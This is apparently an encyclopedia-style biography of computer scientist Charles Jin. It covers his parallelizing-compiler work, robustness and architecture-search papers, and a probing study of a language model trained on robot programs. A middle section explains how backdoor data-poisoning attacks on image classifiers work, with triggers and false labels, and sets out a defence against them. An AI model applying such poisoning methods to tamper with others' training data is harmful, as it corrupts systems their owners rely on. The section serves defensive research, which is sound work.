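# Charles Jin: Career and Research on Programs and Language Models

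## Education, employment and collaborators

Charles C. Jin is a computer scientist whose research ranges from compilers, which translate programs into a form a machine can execute, to the inner workings of language models. He completed a PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in September 2024 under Martin Rinard, a professor who works on software systems. In his thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, Jin (2024) asked how far a model that learns from text alone can come to represent what the text is about.

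People outside Jin's specialty discuss this work because it bears on a long-running dispute over whether language models understand what words mean. Some critics call the models "stochastic parrots" that string words together by statistics without understanding them. Jin and Rinard trained a fairly small model only on text, which consisted of puzzles about a robot on a grid and the programs that solve them. They found information inside the model about where the robot stands partway through a program, which the training text never states. The Decoder's *Training language models on synthetic programs hints at emergent world understanding* presented the result as a contribution to this debate. MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* did the same in August 2024. It quoted Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University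 who was not involved in the study, calling its design "elegant".

### Syntax, semantics and probes

A program's syntax is how it is written, and its semantics is what it does. For example, a robot facing north on an open grid might run the program "move, turnRight, move". The syntax is those three words in that order. The semantics is that the robot moves one square north, turns to face east, and moves one square east.

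If someone changes the robot's manual so that turnRight means "turn left", the same program leaves the robot two squares west of where it finished before. A program's semantics can therefore change while its syntax stays fixed, and Jin's later experiments depend on this.

A formal semantics is the mathematical version of the manual. It specifies how each instruction changes the state of the world. Applying it step by step from a given starting point gives a program trace, the sequence of states that the program passes through. In the example, the robot is first at its starting square facing north, then one square up and still facing north, then on the same square facing east, then one square further east. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) took the meaning of a program to be the collection of all its traces. English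 has no such manual, or at least none that linguists agree on, and Pavlick told MIT News that code is attractive to work with because researchers can observe its semantics directly and manipulate it.

A full trace often holds more detail than needed. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs the program on simplified states instead. For example, someone who knows only that one number is negative and another is positive can tell that their product is negative. For the robot, one could ignore position and track only direction: north, north, east, east. The result is less detailed than the full trace but never wrong. Jin used this technique on neural networks that he treated as programs and on the robot programs.

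A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word, symbol or instruction) in a text. After "move, turnRight", it assigns a probability to each instruction that might follow, and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the one that actually comes next. Training includes no explanation of what the instructions do. As the model processes each token, it computes a long list of unlabeled numbers called its hidden state. A hidden state might encode the robot's direction, or only which words tend to follow which.

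Researchers test whether hidden states contain a chosen fact by using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that fact from the states. To test for direction, a researcher runs the language model over many programs, saves the hidden state after each instruction, and pairs it with the robot's true direction at that point, taken from the trace. The researcher trains the probe on some of these pairs and tests how well it predicts the direction in the rest. High accuracy suggests that the information was in the hidden states.

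It only suggests this, because the probe was itself trained on the correct answers. The hidden states might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to execute them. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) cites earlier work in which, on certain tasks, probes trained on random labels often scored about as well as probes trained on real ones. Both techniques that Jin developed in his thesis address this problem.

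### Reservoir Labs, 2018 to 2020

In 2019 Jin was working at Reservoir Labs in New York on compilers that speed up programs by spreading them over many processors. He had written a 2018 workshop paper with Muthu Baskaran, a colleague there, comparing two ways of dividing a program into tasks under OpenMP, a standard for programs whose processor cores share one memory. His first publications were not about language models.

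Programmers mostly write code as a sequence of steps. Such code benefits little from a machine with dozens of processor cores unless someone works out which steps can run at the same time and which must wait for the results of others. Doing this by hand requires knowledge of the application and the parallel framework, and overlooking a dependence can produce wrong answers. An automatically parallelizing compiler does this analysis itself and turns the sequential program into a parallel one.

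R-Stream is a compiler of this kind. It relies on the polyhedral model, which represents each pass through the body of a nested loop as a point in space. A loop of 100 passes inside another loop of 100 passes becomes a square of 10,000 points. The model also represents which points need results from which others. The compiler can then reorder the computation by transforming the shape, and check that each result is still computed before it is needed. The method is most precise when array positions and loop limits are simple linear expressions of the loop counters. It is less precise when a program uses values from one array to decide where to read in another.

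In 2019 Jin and his colleagues extended the R-Stream compiler to support more runtime systems, the software that assigns tasks to processors while a program is running. Earlier work by Baskaran and others had already enabled R-Stream to target one of these, the Open Community Runtime. *Automatic Parallelization Targeting Asynchronous Task-Based Runtimes*, a conference poster by Jin, Baskaran and Meister, describes a generic layer between the compiler and the runtimes. The compiler produces code for this layer, and a separate implementation of the layer connects it to each runtime. They built two implementations, one for OpenMP and one for Legion, which can also run on machines whose processors do not share memory. Jonathan Springer joined them for a fuller presentation in Waltham, Massachusetts, that September.

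Jin, Baskaran and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Parallelization to Asynchronous Task-Based Runtimes Through a Generic Runtime Layer*, illustrated the first step with a loop that counts from 0 to 63. The compiler splits the loop into four tasks of sixteen passes each, and similarly splits a 64-by-64 array into four blocks. Each task has a count of the tasks that must finish before it can start. If task C needs results from A and B, its count starts at two, and A and B each lower it by one when they finish. C can start once the count reaches zero and its blocks of data are available. The runtime creates tasks only as their turn approaches and frees them when they are done. This avoids the overhead of laying out the whole task graph at the start and reduces the need to work out dependences while the program runs.

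Jin and colleagues reported that, on a server running 64 threads, the automatically generated OpenMP code ran 23.0 times as fast as the sequential code, by geometric mean over their benchmarks. Hand-optimized OpenMP code ran 21.0 times as fast, and the Legion version 9.5 times. The generated code cut the running time of the image-recognition network ResNet-50 from 137 seconds to 2.6, compared with 4.0 for the hand-optimized version. The hand-optimized code was faster on another network, GoogLeNet.

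The reported averages need some caution because they differ from the geometric means calculated from the six sets of timings on the poster, and Jin and colleagues give no reason for the difference. The calculated means are roughly 20 for the generated OpenMP code, 18 for the hand-optimized code and 3 for Legion. The ordering is unchanged and the generated code still narrowly leads the hand-optimized code, but Legion looks much weaker. On one benchmark, sparse matrix-vector multiplication, Legion took about twelve times as long as the original sequential program, partly because the test machine had shared memory, so Legion incurred the overhead of a distributed system without any of the benefit. Jin and colleagues called this version experimental and put more weight on the labour it saved. From an average of 96 lines of sequential source, the compiler generated 2,315 lines for distributed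 memory.

The US Department of Energy helped fund this research. The September slides listed Kokkos, another parallel programming framework, as a possible next target, and Jin's last known publication on the subject is a 2020 conference paper on compiling to Kokkos. Baskaran continued working on the subject and was still presenting it for Reservoir Labs in October 2021, in *Automatic Optimization and Code Generation for Asynchronous Task-Based Runtimes* (Baskaran, 2021).

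The Charles Jin of Reservoir Labs is almost certainly the Charles Jin of MIT, although no public CV or homepage confirms it. The bibliographic site CSAuthors, on its page *Charles Jin*, lists the compiler papers and the MIT papers together under one ORCID, an identifier that researchers register to distinguish themselves from others with the same name. MIT's thesis repository gives the same ORCID in its entry for Jin (2024), so the identifier belongs to the MIT researcher. The link to Reservoir Labs still depends on CSAuthors having assembled its list correctly. Both sets of papers use mathematical methods for analysing programs, which is slight further evidence that they are by the same person.

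### MIT and Google Research

At MIT, Jin joined Martin Rinard's group, which worked mainly on software. Rinard earned his first degree at Brown University in 1984, worked for two startups, and completed a PhD at Stanford in 1994, according to Researchr's *Martin C. Rinard* page. He came to MIT in 1997 and became a full professor in 2006. He now holds the Joan and Irwin M. Jacobs chair in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. The MIT EECS page *Martin Rinard* lists his research area as programming languages and software engineering.

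Rinard is also a member of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). His homepage there, MIT CSAIL's *Martin Rinard*, lists subjects including computer security, program analysis and compilation, software reliability, machine learning paired with programming, and approximate computing, which accepts slightly inexact results in return for savings such as speed. In 2025, as MIT CSAIL reported, he won the Outstanding Research Award of SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery. A student with a background in compilers would have found much of the group's work familiar. Jin studies language models through the formal semantics of a programming language, which fits the group's habits better than those of a typical laboratory for language research.

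The date of Jin's arrival at MIT is undocumented. His earliest machine learning papers are from 2020, the same year as the Kokkos paper, so he probably arrived around then. MIT CSAIL's directory entry, *Charles Jin*, still listed him as a graduate student in January 2024, and MIT News described him as a PhD student that August. His thesis is dated September 2024.

*Charles Jin* has fifteen entries from 2018 to 2024, but they cover fewer than fifteen separate projects. The architecture-search work, for example, appears as both a preprint and a journal article. The early MIT papers deal with the robustness of trained models and with learning from synthetic data. Later work covers data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training examples to make the trained model misbehave. A 2023 preprint on systems of cooperating agents is less closely related to the rest.

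Rinard is Jin's most important collaborator in the later work, as the only co-author on both language-model studies behind the thesis. dblp's *BibTeX records* for Rinard also list a 2023 conference paper that Melinda Sun wrote with Jin and Rinard on defending models against data poisoning.

Jin also did one substantial project at Google Research. *Neural Architecture Search using Property Guided Synthesis* (Jin, Phothilimthana and Roy, 2022) presents a method for designing neural networks automatically. Phitchaya Mangpo Phothilimthana worked at Google. Sudip Roy had moved to the AI company Cohere by the time the paper came out, but according to a footnote, he and Jin did their share of the work while at Google Research. The footnote gives no dates or job titles, so Jin may have been an intern or held some other post. The project is related to his compiler research in that it treats a neural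 network as a program and uses abstract interpretation to work out the network's properties without running it.

Three grants from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, helped pay for the first language-model study. In the paper, Jin and Rinard thank six people for comments on an earlier version, including Armando Solar-Lezama and Jacob Andreas.

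No public source that can be reliably linked to this Charles Jin documents his undergraduate degree, a master's thesis at MIT, the members of his thesis committee, or any job or publication since 2024.

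## Robustness, data poisoning and neural architecture search, 2020 to 2023

Jin's first machine learning papers at MIT are about the ways image classifiers fail. These are neural networks that sort pictures into classes such as "horse" or "truck". An attacker can alter the picture being classified or tamper with the pictures the network learns from. Jin worked on defences against both attacks, and then on a method for designing networks automatically, before he published anything on language models.

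### Small changes to a picture

A change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. The standard defence, adversarial training, attacks the network at every training step and trains it on the altered images. This is slow because each attack requires its own search. In *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Jin and Rinard (2020) tried to make networks robust without attacking them during training.

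Jin and Rinard called a classifier stable at an image if no small change to the image alters its answer, and robust if that answer is also correct. Ordinary training already rewards correct answers, so they added penalties for instability.

For each training picture, the method makes two altered copies. The first has every colour value moved up or down at random by a small fixed amount, and the second has each value moved the opposite way. One penalty grows with the difference between the network's outputs for the two copies. The network's internal units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and the output is a linear function of the input as long as the same units are passing numbers on. A second penalty grows roughly with the number of units that switch between one copy and the other, so training favours networks that are close to linear around each picture.

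In March 2020 Jin and Rinard reported 70% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could move each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They revised the paper that September under the title *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, and the figure fell to 40.5%, or 36.9% against a stronger set of attacks. The training settings also changed, so the figures describe different networks, but the lower ones are safer to rely on. In their comparison, standard adversarial training scored 45.8% under attack and 87% on unaltered pictures, where the new method scored 70%. The new method's advantage was that it trained in three hours on one graphics processor, compared with 80 hours for the standard method.

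In the revision, Jin and Rinard also verified mathematically that a smaller network was robust on 21% of the test pictures. They called this state of the art, but that holds only against the other exactly verified network in their comparison. Methods that certify robustness by approximation reached up to 35%. Jin and Rinard also acknowledged a gap in the theory, because their penalties smooth the network on average, whereas stability is about the worst case.

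A classifier can also go wrong by relying on the background, for example by recognising cows from the grass they stand on. *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (2020), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, describes a way to train classifiers to ignore the background. The method requires separate control over objects and backgrounds. For example, someone could paste one drawing of a road sign onto many unrelated backgrounds. The algorithm then minimises a formal measure of how much the background affects the classifier's answer. Classifiers trained on a single synthetic image per class could recognise natural photographs, and were competitive with other methods for scarce data while using far less data. People who make all their own training images also need not worry about where the images came from.

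### Poisoned training data

Most developers have to worry about data poisoning because they gather training data from sources they do not control. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small mark, called the trigger, to some of the training pictures and usually gives those pictures a false label. Earlier researchers had shown that a sticker could make a compromised classifier read stop signs as speed limit signs. Such a classifier stays accurate on pictures without the trigger, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything.

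Several earlier defences trained a network on the suspect data and then looked for unusual patterns in its hidden layers. By 2020, other researchers had broken three of these defences with a single attack that made poisoned images look normal in those layers. In *Provable Guarantees against Data Poisoning Using Self-Expansion and Compatibility*, Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) instead studied how groups of training examples affect one another during training. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, which grew out of this work, appeared at ICLR in 2023.

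They began by measuring how well a set of examples "generalizes to itself". A model is trained on a random fraction of a set S and tested on all of S. Its average error, averaged again over many such draws, is the self-expansion error e(S). The error e(S|T) is measured the same way, except that the training sample is drawn from S and a second set T combined. T is compatible with S if e(S|T) is no higher than e(S), meaning that T does no harm, and incompatible if e(S|T) is no lower than e(S), meaning that T does not help.

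A toy dataset shows why this is useful. Suppose there are eight pictures of stop signs, six clean ones labeled "stop" and two with a sticker and the false label "speed limit". The model is very crude. It uses only the shape of the sign, and gives every sign of that shape whichever label was most common in its training sample.

- Trained on part of the clean set, it answers "stop" and gets all six clean pictures right, so the clean set's error is 0.
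- Trained on part of the poisoned set, it answers "speed limit" and matches both poisoned labels, so that set's error is also 0.
- Trained on part of the mixture, it must give all eight pictures the same answer. It gets at least two of them wrong, so the mixture's error is at least 25%.

A search for the subset with the lowest error would therefore avoid mixtures. The general proof is short. Let M be a mixture of a clean part C and a poisoned part P, with |M| standing for the number of examples in M. The total error on M is the error on its two parts:

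|M| e(M) = |C| e(C|P) + |P| e(P|C)

If the two parts are incompatible, removing each part's influence on the other cannot increase the error, so the right-hand side is at least |C| e(C) + |P| e(P). At least one part must then have an error no higher than the mixture's. The smallest subset with the lowest possible error is therefore either all clean or all poisoned. The defender removes this subset and repeats the search on the remaining data until the whole dataset is divided into pure groups.

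The defender still does not know which groups are clean, so it decides by a vote. A model trained on each group votes to accept a group if it agrees with most of that group's labels, and its vote is weighted by the size of the group it was trained on. In the toy dataset, the clean group accepts itself and rejects the poisoned one with a weight of six, and the poisoned group does the reverse with a weight of two, so the clean group wins.

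The guarantee requires that clean and poisoned data be incompatible and that the defender find the lowest-error subset. The vote works only if most of the data is clean and a model trained on one clean group does better than chance on the others. Jin and colleagues argued that incompatibility is realistic because a typical trigger sits in a corner of the picture and is unrelated to what the picture shows. They also measured it for several attacks, and it held with small exceptions. But it depends on the model, because a large network could detect the trigger, memorise both rules and fit the mixed data without error. They therefore trained on only a fraction of each set and stopped training early.

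Checking every subset of 50,000 pictures is infeasible, so the practical algorithm approximates the search. It starts with the full dataset, trains a network briefly on a random quarter, and ranks all the pictures by how badly the network does on them. It keeps the pictures with the best results, trains again on a sample of those, and narrows the selection until about an eighth of the data is left. Eight rounds divide the whole dataset into eight groups. Jin and colleagues ran this three times on CIFAR-10 to get 24 groups, trained a network on each, and had the networks vote on individual pictures. They proved that a simplified version of the narrowing step converges, but not that it finds the best subset. "Provable" in the 2021 title therefore refers to the idealised procedure rather than the software they tested.

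In those tests, a defence counted as successful if the trigger worked less than 1% of the time. The method succeeded in 134 of 165 scenarios, which covered several kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs. In one CIFAR-10 scenario, 10% of the horse pictures carried a trigger and the label "deer". The trigger then worked 88% of the time on an undefended network, 80% and 73% of the time with two earlier defences, and never with the new method. The method also discarded some 3,800 clean pictures, which lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about two and a half percentage points.

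The method's failures tended to come at higher levels of poisoning. Against larger, semi-transparent triggers on CIFAR-10, it met the 1% standard in only one of eight scenarios when 20% of a class was poisoned. For one pair of traffic signs, it failed even at 5%. When it failed, it often let nearly all the poison through. With 20% of the bird pictures mislabelled as dogs, it missed 981 of the 1,000 poisoned examples.

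The defence held up against attackers who had planned for one. An outside evaluator tried the attack that had broken the three earlier methods, and the trigger worked at most 3.3% of the time. Jin and colleagues then gave an attacker full knowledge of their algorithm, and the defence still succeeded in 20 of 24 scenarios, compared with 22 against an attacker without that knowledge. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), by other researchers, cites the 2021 preprint several times.

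### Designing networks by their properties

Jin's 2022 paper with Phothilimthana and Roy is about designing better neural network architectures. A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and their order. Researchers had mostly designed architectures by hand. Automatic searches tended either to adjust a few settings of a fixed design or to make one tiny change at a time. A large random change almost always makes a network worse.

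Jin and colleagues treated the network as a program and searched over descriptions of what its parts do. Their system, αNAS, describes a piece of a network by three properties:

- Depth is the number of alternating linear and nonlinear steps. A network needs both, because a stack of purely linear steps collapses into a single one.
- Mixing records which parts of the input can influence each part of the output. In one common operation, for example, each output point draws on a small patch of the image, and in another it draws on a single point.
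- Shape is the size of the output for a given size of input.

The system works these out by abstract interpretation, going through the operations one by one.

At each step of the search, αNAS takes an existing network, picks a piece of it at random, infers the piece's properties, and alters them slightly, for example by raising the depth from three to four. It then builds a new piece with the altered properties, replaces the old one with it, and trains the resulting network to evaluate it. Later steps are more likely to start from better networks.

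Building the new piece is the hard part because, with 1,402 possible operations at each position, there are almost four trillion sequences of just four operations. (The paper says 3.8 billion, apparently by mistake.) Jin and colleagues avoided trying them all by defining a distance between a partly built piece and the target properties. They proved that some available operation always reduces this distance, so the system can add operations one at a time without backtracking. This took 67 seconds on average, compared with 1,932 seconds for trying combinations in random order. Training one candidate took about 600 seconds.

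They started one search from ResNet-34, a well-known image classifier, on CIFAR-10. It produced a network with about the same accuracy but 96% fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), down from 21.3 million to 0.8 million. When they replaced pieces at random and ignored the properties, the search made almost no progress, which is good evidence that the search's success depended on the properties.

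ImageNet, with 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, was a harder test. αNAS started from a Vision Transformer, an image classifier built from the kind of layers used in language models, and found a version with 30% fewer parameters, 28% fewer arithmetic operations and very slightly higher accuracy. The abstract rounds both reductions to 30%. It also reports a 7% reduction on EfficientNet, an already efficient design, "without any degradation in accuracy". Accuracy was roughly unchanged after the short training used in the search, but after full training the smaller network scored 74.3% and the original 75.2%.

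Every search began with a working network design and kept its overall layout. The comparisons with two rival systems were partial, because Jin and colleagues copied only the rivals' ways of making changes and ran them inside their own framework. The code is in the public repository of Google Research, where Jin did his share of the work, according to the footnote.

### The move to language models

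Jin's research subjects overlapped in time. *Charles Jin* has three entries for 2023: the ICLR paper on poisoning, the first preprint on meaning in language models, and *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, a preprint on groups of cooperating agents. Both entries for 2024 are about language models.

Jin's earlier papers do not explain why he took up the question of whether language models represent meaning. The closest they come is a line at the end of the αNAS paper, where he and his co-authors left "language modeling or audio speech recognition" to future work. That line is about using αNAS to design networks for those tasks, not about whether such networks represent meaning.

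Jin used abstract interpretation again in the language-model research, applying it to the programs in the training text and then looking for the resulting facts inside the network. His experience with the technique probably made the new question easier to approach, though this is an inference from the methods.

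## The experiment on a language model trained on robot programs

Jin's first study of language models went through several versions in a year. Jin and Rinard posted the first, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, as a preprint in May 2023. Two more versions, *Can Chatbots “Understand”?* and *Meaning in Language Models*, followed at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The final paper, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, appeared at ICML in 2024. By then Jin and Rinard had rebuilt the experiment and dropped the word "meaning" from the title.

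### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

The study is partly a reply to *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), in which the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends by it.

In their best-known illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages in English through an undersea cable, and an octopus taps the cable. The octopus knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and it eventually predicts one islander's replies well enough to take that person's place in small talk. Then the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for advice. The octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut, so it can only send back something vague and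 encouraging.

Bender and Koller made a similar argument about code. They imagined a language model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, without any sample inputs or outputs. Asking this model to run a program would be unfair, they argued, because nothing in its training showed what the instructions do. They acknowledged that real code often includes unit tests, which pair an input with the expected output. A system could conceivably learn meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

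Jin and Rinard set out to reject the hypothesis that a model trained only to predict the next token cannot learn the semantics of the programs it is trained on. Their training text includes input-output pairs, so the experiment is more relevant to the remark about unit tests than to the main argument. A positive result would mean that a model can learn from such pairs without being specially equipped to do so. It would not mean that a model can learn semantics from programs alone, and it would provide little evidence about speakers' intentions, since nobody intends anything by a randomly generated program.

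### The robot and its programs

Karel is a small teaching language that dates from the 1970s at Stanford. Its programs steer a robot around a grid containing obstacles and markers. Jin and Rinard left out loops and conditions and kept five instructions:

- move takes the robot one square forward, or does nothing if an obstacle is in the way.
- turnRight and turnLeft turn it on the spot.
- putMarker and pickMarker add a marker to its square or remove one.

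For the ICML version, Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. They ran each program on five random grids and wrote out the grids before and after as text, with one token per square, followed by the program itself. They trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch on this text, which took about eight days on one graphics processor. The text included each robot's starting and final positions but not its positions in between.

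For each test, they gave the model five new pairs of grids and had it write a program by choosing the most probable instruction at each step. A program counted as correct if it worked on all five pairs, even if it differed from the program that had produced them. By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs were correct.

The preprint had used an easier set of programs and a narrower measurement:

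| | Preprint (2023) | ICML paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Training programs | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Instructions per program | 1 to 8, average 2.5 | 6 to 10 |
| Correct programs after training | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| Facts the probe predicts | direction | position, direction, obstacle ahead |
| Probes | linear | linear, one-layer, two-layer |

About half of the preprint's programs had only one instruction, so the lower score in 2024 comes from a harder test. (The preprint's accuracies for each program length average about 98.9%, not 96.4%, and Jin and Rinard do not explain the difference.)

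The claims also became narrower. In the preprint, Jin and Rinard rejected the hypotheses that such models can only repeat surface correlations in their training text and that they cannot assign meaning to it. They concluded that "meaning is learnable from form". In the ICML paper, they concluded only that language models of code can acquire the formal semantics of programs.

Jin and Rinard's main evidence against the first hypothesis was that the model wrote shorter programs than those it had trained on, averaging about 1.6 instructions compared with 2.5. Shortening a program without breaking it seems to require some knowledge of which instructions cancel out, whereas anyone can lengthen one by adding a left turn and then a right turn. This evidence is fairly weak because always taking the most probable instruction can itself favour short programs, as they acknowledged when they moved the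 finding to an appendix in 2024. Oddly, the preprint's model also never wrote a program of three instructions. It added a putMarker to each program that would have had three, which did no harm because the robot hides the markers on its own square.

### What the probes found

As the model wrote programs, Jin and Rinard probed its hidden states for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. Their overall score, the semantic content, is the geometric mean of the probe's accuracies in predicting these three features.

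They used three probes. The linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, whereas the one-layer and two-layer probes are small neural networks that can combine them in more complicated ways. At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2%, the one-layer probe 79.1% and the two-layer probe 82.3%. A larger probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it is also more capable of computing the answer itself.

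The model's training fell into three phases. In the first, which Jin compared to a baby's babbling, it repeated a small number of programs. It then picked up the syntax and wrote more varied programs that looked plausible but mostly failed. In the second half of training, it wrote more and more correct programs, and the semantic content rose almost linearly with the share that were correct (R² = 0.90 for the linear probe). This is consistent with the model learning what the instructions do, but doesn't prove it, because many things improve together as a model trains.

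The model might also have remembered robot positions from its training text instead of working them out. Jin and Rinard could check this because every training program had at least six instructions, so the grids in the text never showed the result of running just the first one to five. If the model were only recalling results, the probes should do much better from the sixth step onward. The two-layer probe's accuracy on position instead fell gradually, from 93.3% after one step to 74.9% after five and 73.6% after six, as one would expect if small errors build up during execution. But the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% to 59.9% at the sixth step, so Jin and Rinard concluded that the model does some recall as well.

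### Giving the instructions new meanings

The probe could still have been simply following a list of instructions stored in the hidden states. In MIT News, Jin compared such a probe to a forensics analyst who seems to have found the robot's movements in a pile of data but has actually worked them out from the instructions.

The semantic probing intervention is meant to test for this. Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings, reran the model's programs under those meanings, and trained a new probe to predict the new results from the old hidden states. They did this once with left and right swapped, and once with every instruction reassigned. In the second case turnRight means "move" and move means "turn left". Here is what happens to a robot that starts out facing north on an open grid and runs "turnRight, move":

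| After | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | Fully reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | starting square, facing east | starting square, facing west | one square north, facing north |
| move | one square east, facing east | one square west, facing west | one square north, facing west |

If the hidden states contain only a list of instructions, a new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the first probe learned the old ones. If they contain the robot's position and direction, the new probe has to convert a state such as "one square east, facing east" into the one the new meanings would give, so it should do worse.

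The new probes did do worse:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | Fully reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The preprint's results had looked more dramatic, because its probe for the reassigned meanings did no better than guessing at any step after the first. But that probe was linear and predicted only direction.

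### How much the small gaps can show

The two-layer probe loses only 1.7 percentage points when left and right are swapped. One would expect a small loss even if the model does track the robot, because the swapped path mirrors the original unless an obstacle gets in the way, and a good probe could learn to do the mirroring. So the small gap isn't evidence against Jin and Rinard, but we also can't tell from it how much of the original 82.3% comes from the model and how much from the probe.

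The way the gap developed is better evidence. During the babbling phase, the probes scored surprisingly well because there were so few different programs to learn. They scored about equally well with left and right swapped, which suggests that the probes themselves, rather than the model, accounted for the scores. The gap appeared only later, as the model began to write correct programs. For the two-layer probe, this trend was statistically significant with left and right swapped (p = 0.011) but not with the instructions fully reassigned (p = 0.169). These tests compare snapshots from training, so they don't show whether a second model trained in the same way would give the same result.

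The comparison also assumes that a list of instructions is equally easy to follow under either set of meanings, which is doubtful for the full reassignment. Originally, two of the five instructions turn the robot, and the two marker instructions affect neither its position nor its direction. After the reassignment, four of the five turn it. A probe that only followed the list would have more turns to track and might do worse for that reason alone. But early in training, the probes often did better on the reassigned meanings, and Jin and Rinard suggested that some sets of programs are easier under one set of meanings than the other.

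Swapping left and right avoids this problem but may have another. The model's prompt includes the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. A probe could use these grids to help infer the original path, but they would help less with the mirrored path.

Jin and Rinard also blanked out the final grids, fed the model programs from the dataset, and probed its hidden states again. For the state one step back, the two-layer probe scored 82.5% with the original meanings and 82.4% with left and right swapped. Its gap was at most 0.2 points across the five time steps they examined, and the linear probe's was at most 0.7 points. Full reassignment still lowered the two-layer probe's score by 4.8 to 12.5 points, which Jin and Rinard took as strong support for their conclusion. They also pointed out that the swap is a demanding control because mirroring is so easy. But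 the swap seems to be the fairer control, and it showed almost no gap without the final grids, so the intervention is only modest evidence that the model tracks the robot. In their next study, Jin and Rinard concluded that these controls were not valid baselines.

### Does the model plan ahead?

Jin and Rinard also claimed that the model encodes what it will write before writing it. They trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two steps ahead, and compared them with a simple baseline that predicts the state won't change. This baseline does quite well because many instructions leave the robot where it is.

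The two-layer probe scored 79.2% one step ahead, below the baseline's 83.9%. Two steps ahead, it scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for the baseline. This was the only case in which a probe beat the baseline.

This understates the evidence somewhat, because the baseline starts from the robot's true current state, while the probe has to read that state from the model, which it does with 82.3% accuracy. A probe that read the current state and assumed no change would score about 62% two steps ahead, if its reading errors were unrelated to whether the robot's state changed. The actual score is much higher. The preprint contains a fairer comparison, limited to the robot's direction. The best possible guess from the current direction was right 62.2% of the time one step ahead and 40.7% two steps ahead. When a probe had read the current direction correctly, Jin and Rinard could predict the later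 directions 68.4% and 61.0% of the time.

So the hidden states probably contain some information about what comes next. Some of this is unsurprising, since the model has to compute its next instruction from them. The final grids are also in the prompt, and knowing where the robot must end up helps to predict where it will be in two steps. Jin and Rinard wrote that the result suggests "a notion of intent", but the experiment doesn't show that the model has a plan in any sense beyond having this information.

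### Press coverage and Jin's public views

Jin commented most fully in public in the August 2024 MIT News article. He said the high share of correct programs had made him expect the model to understand the language, and the results showed that such models were capable of "much more than just blindly stitching words together". He called the version with changed meanings a "Bizarro World". He acknowledged that the programming language was very simple and the model relatively small, and said the next study would use a more general setting. He hoped later work could use the findings to improve how language models are trained.

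The article differs from the paper in a few places. It gives the number of training puzzles as "over 1 million", which is close to the preprint's figure but twice that of the ICML paper. It illustrates a changed meaning with "up" becoming "down", but Karel has no such instructions. It also describes the new probe as unable to interpret the model, but the two-layer probe still scored 80.6% with left and right swapped.

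Ellie Pavlick, the Brown University researcher who praised the design, called the findings "optimistic" and said they suggested that "maybe" language models can learn something deeper about what language means. Rinard said more definitely that the language model develops an internal model of the robot's world. But he told MIT News that it was an open question whether the language model uses this internal model to solve the puzzles, and the experiments were not designed to answer it. A probe can find information in a hidden state even if the language model doesn't use that information in what it does next.

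One way to answer Rinard's question is to edit the hidden states and see whether the model's output changes. The team instead kept the model unchanged, changed the meanings of the instructions, and trained new probes. The Decoder's article about the preprint, *Language models defy 'Stochastic Parrot' narrative, display semantic learning*, incorrectly reported that the team had changed the model's internal states. The Decoder's later article mentioned a study that did make such edits, to a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Changing that model's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted.

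Other researchers doubt how far results like these extend. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa argued that language models' apparent world models often fail under closer inspection. He holds that understanding requires a world model that still works in unfamiliar conditions. Jin and Rinard's model did handle programs shorter than any it had trained on, but the robot, the five instructions and the kind of grid were always the same.

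Imagination in Action's *AI Frontiers & Implications* (2024) lists Jin among the speakers at a summit held with MIT's computer science laboratory on 7 June 2024. The title of his twelve-minute talk for Imagination in Action, *The Case for Language Understanding in LLMs* (2024), suggests that he was willing to argue outright that language models understand language. He was more cautious in his thesis that September, where he asked only how far such understanding goes.

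Jin has made no known public statement on AI safety or the risks of AI. The ICML paper's impact statement reveals little about his views because it uses the conference's standard wording, which is that the work has many potential consequences for society but none that needs to be singled out.

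## The causal theory of probing and the doctoral thesis

When Jin and Rinard gave the robot's instructions new meanings, they found a gap between two probe scores. They had no rule for deciding when such a gap shows that the language model, rather than the probe, has learned something. They proposed one in *Latent Causal Probing*, presented at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM).

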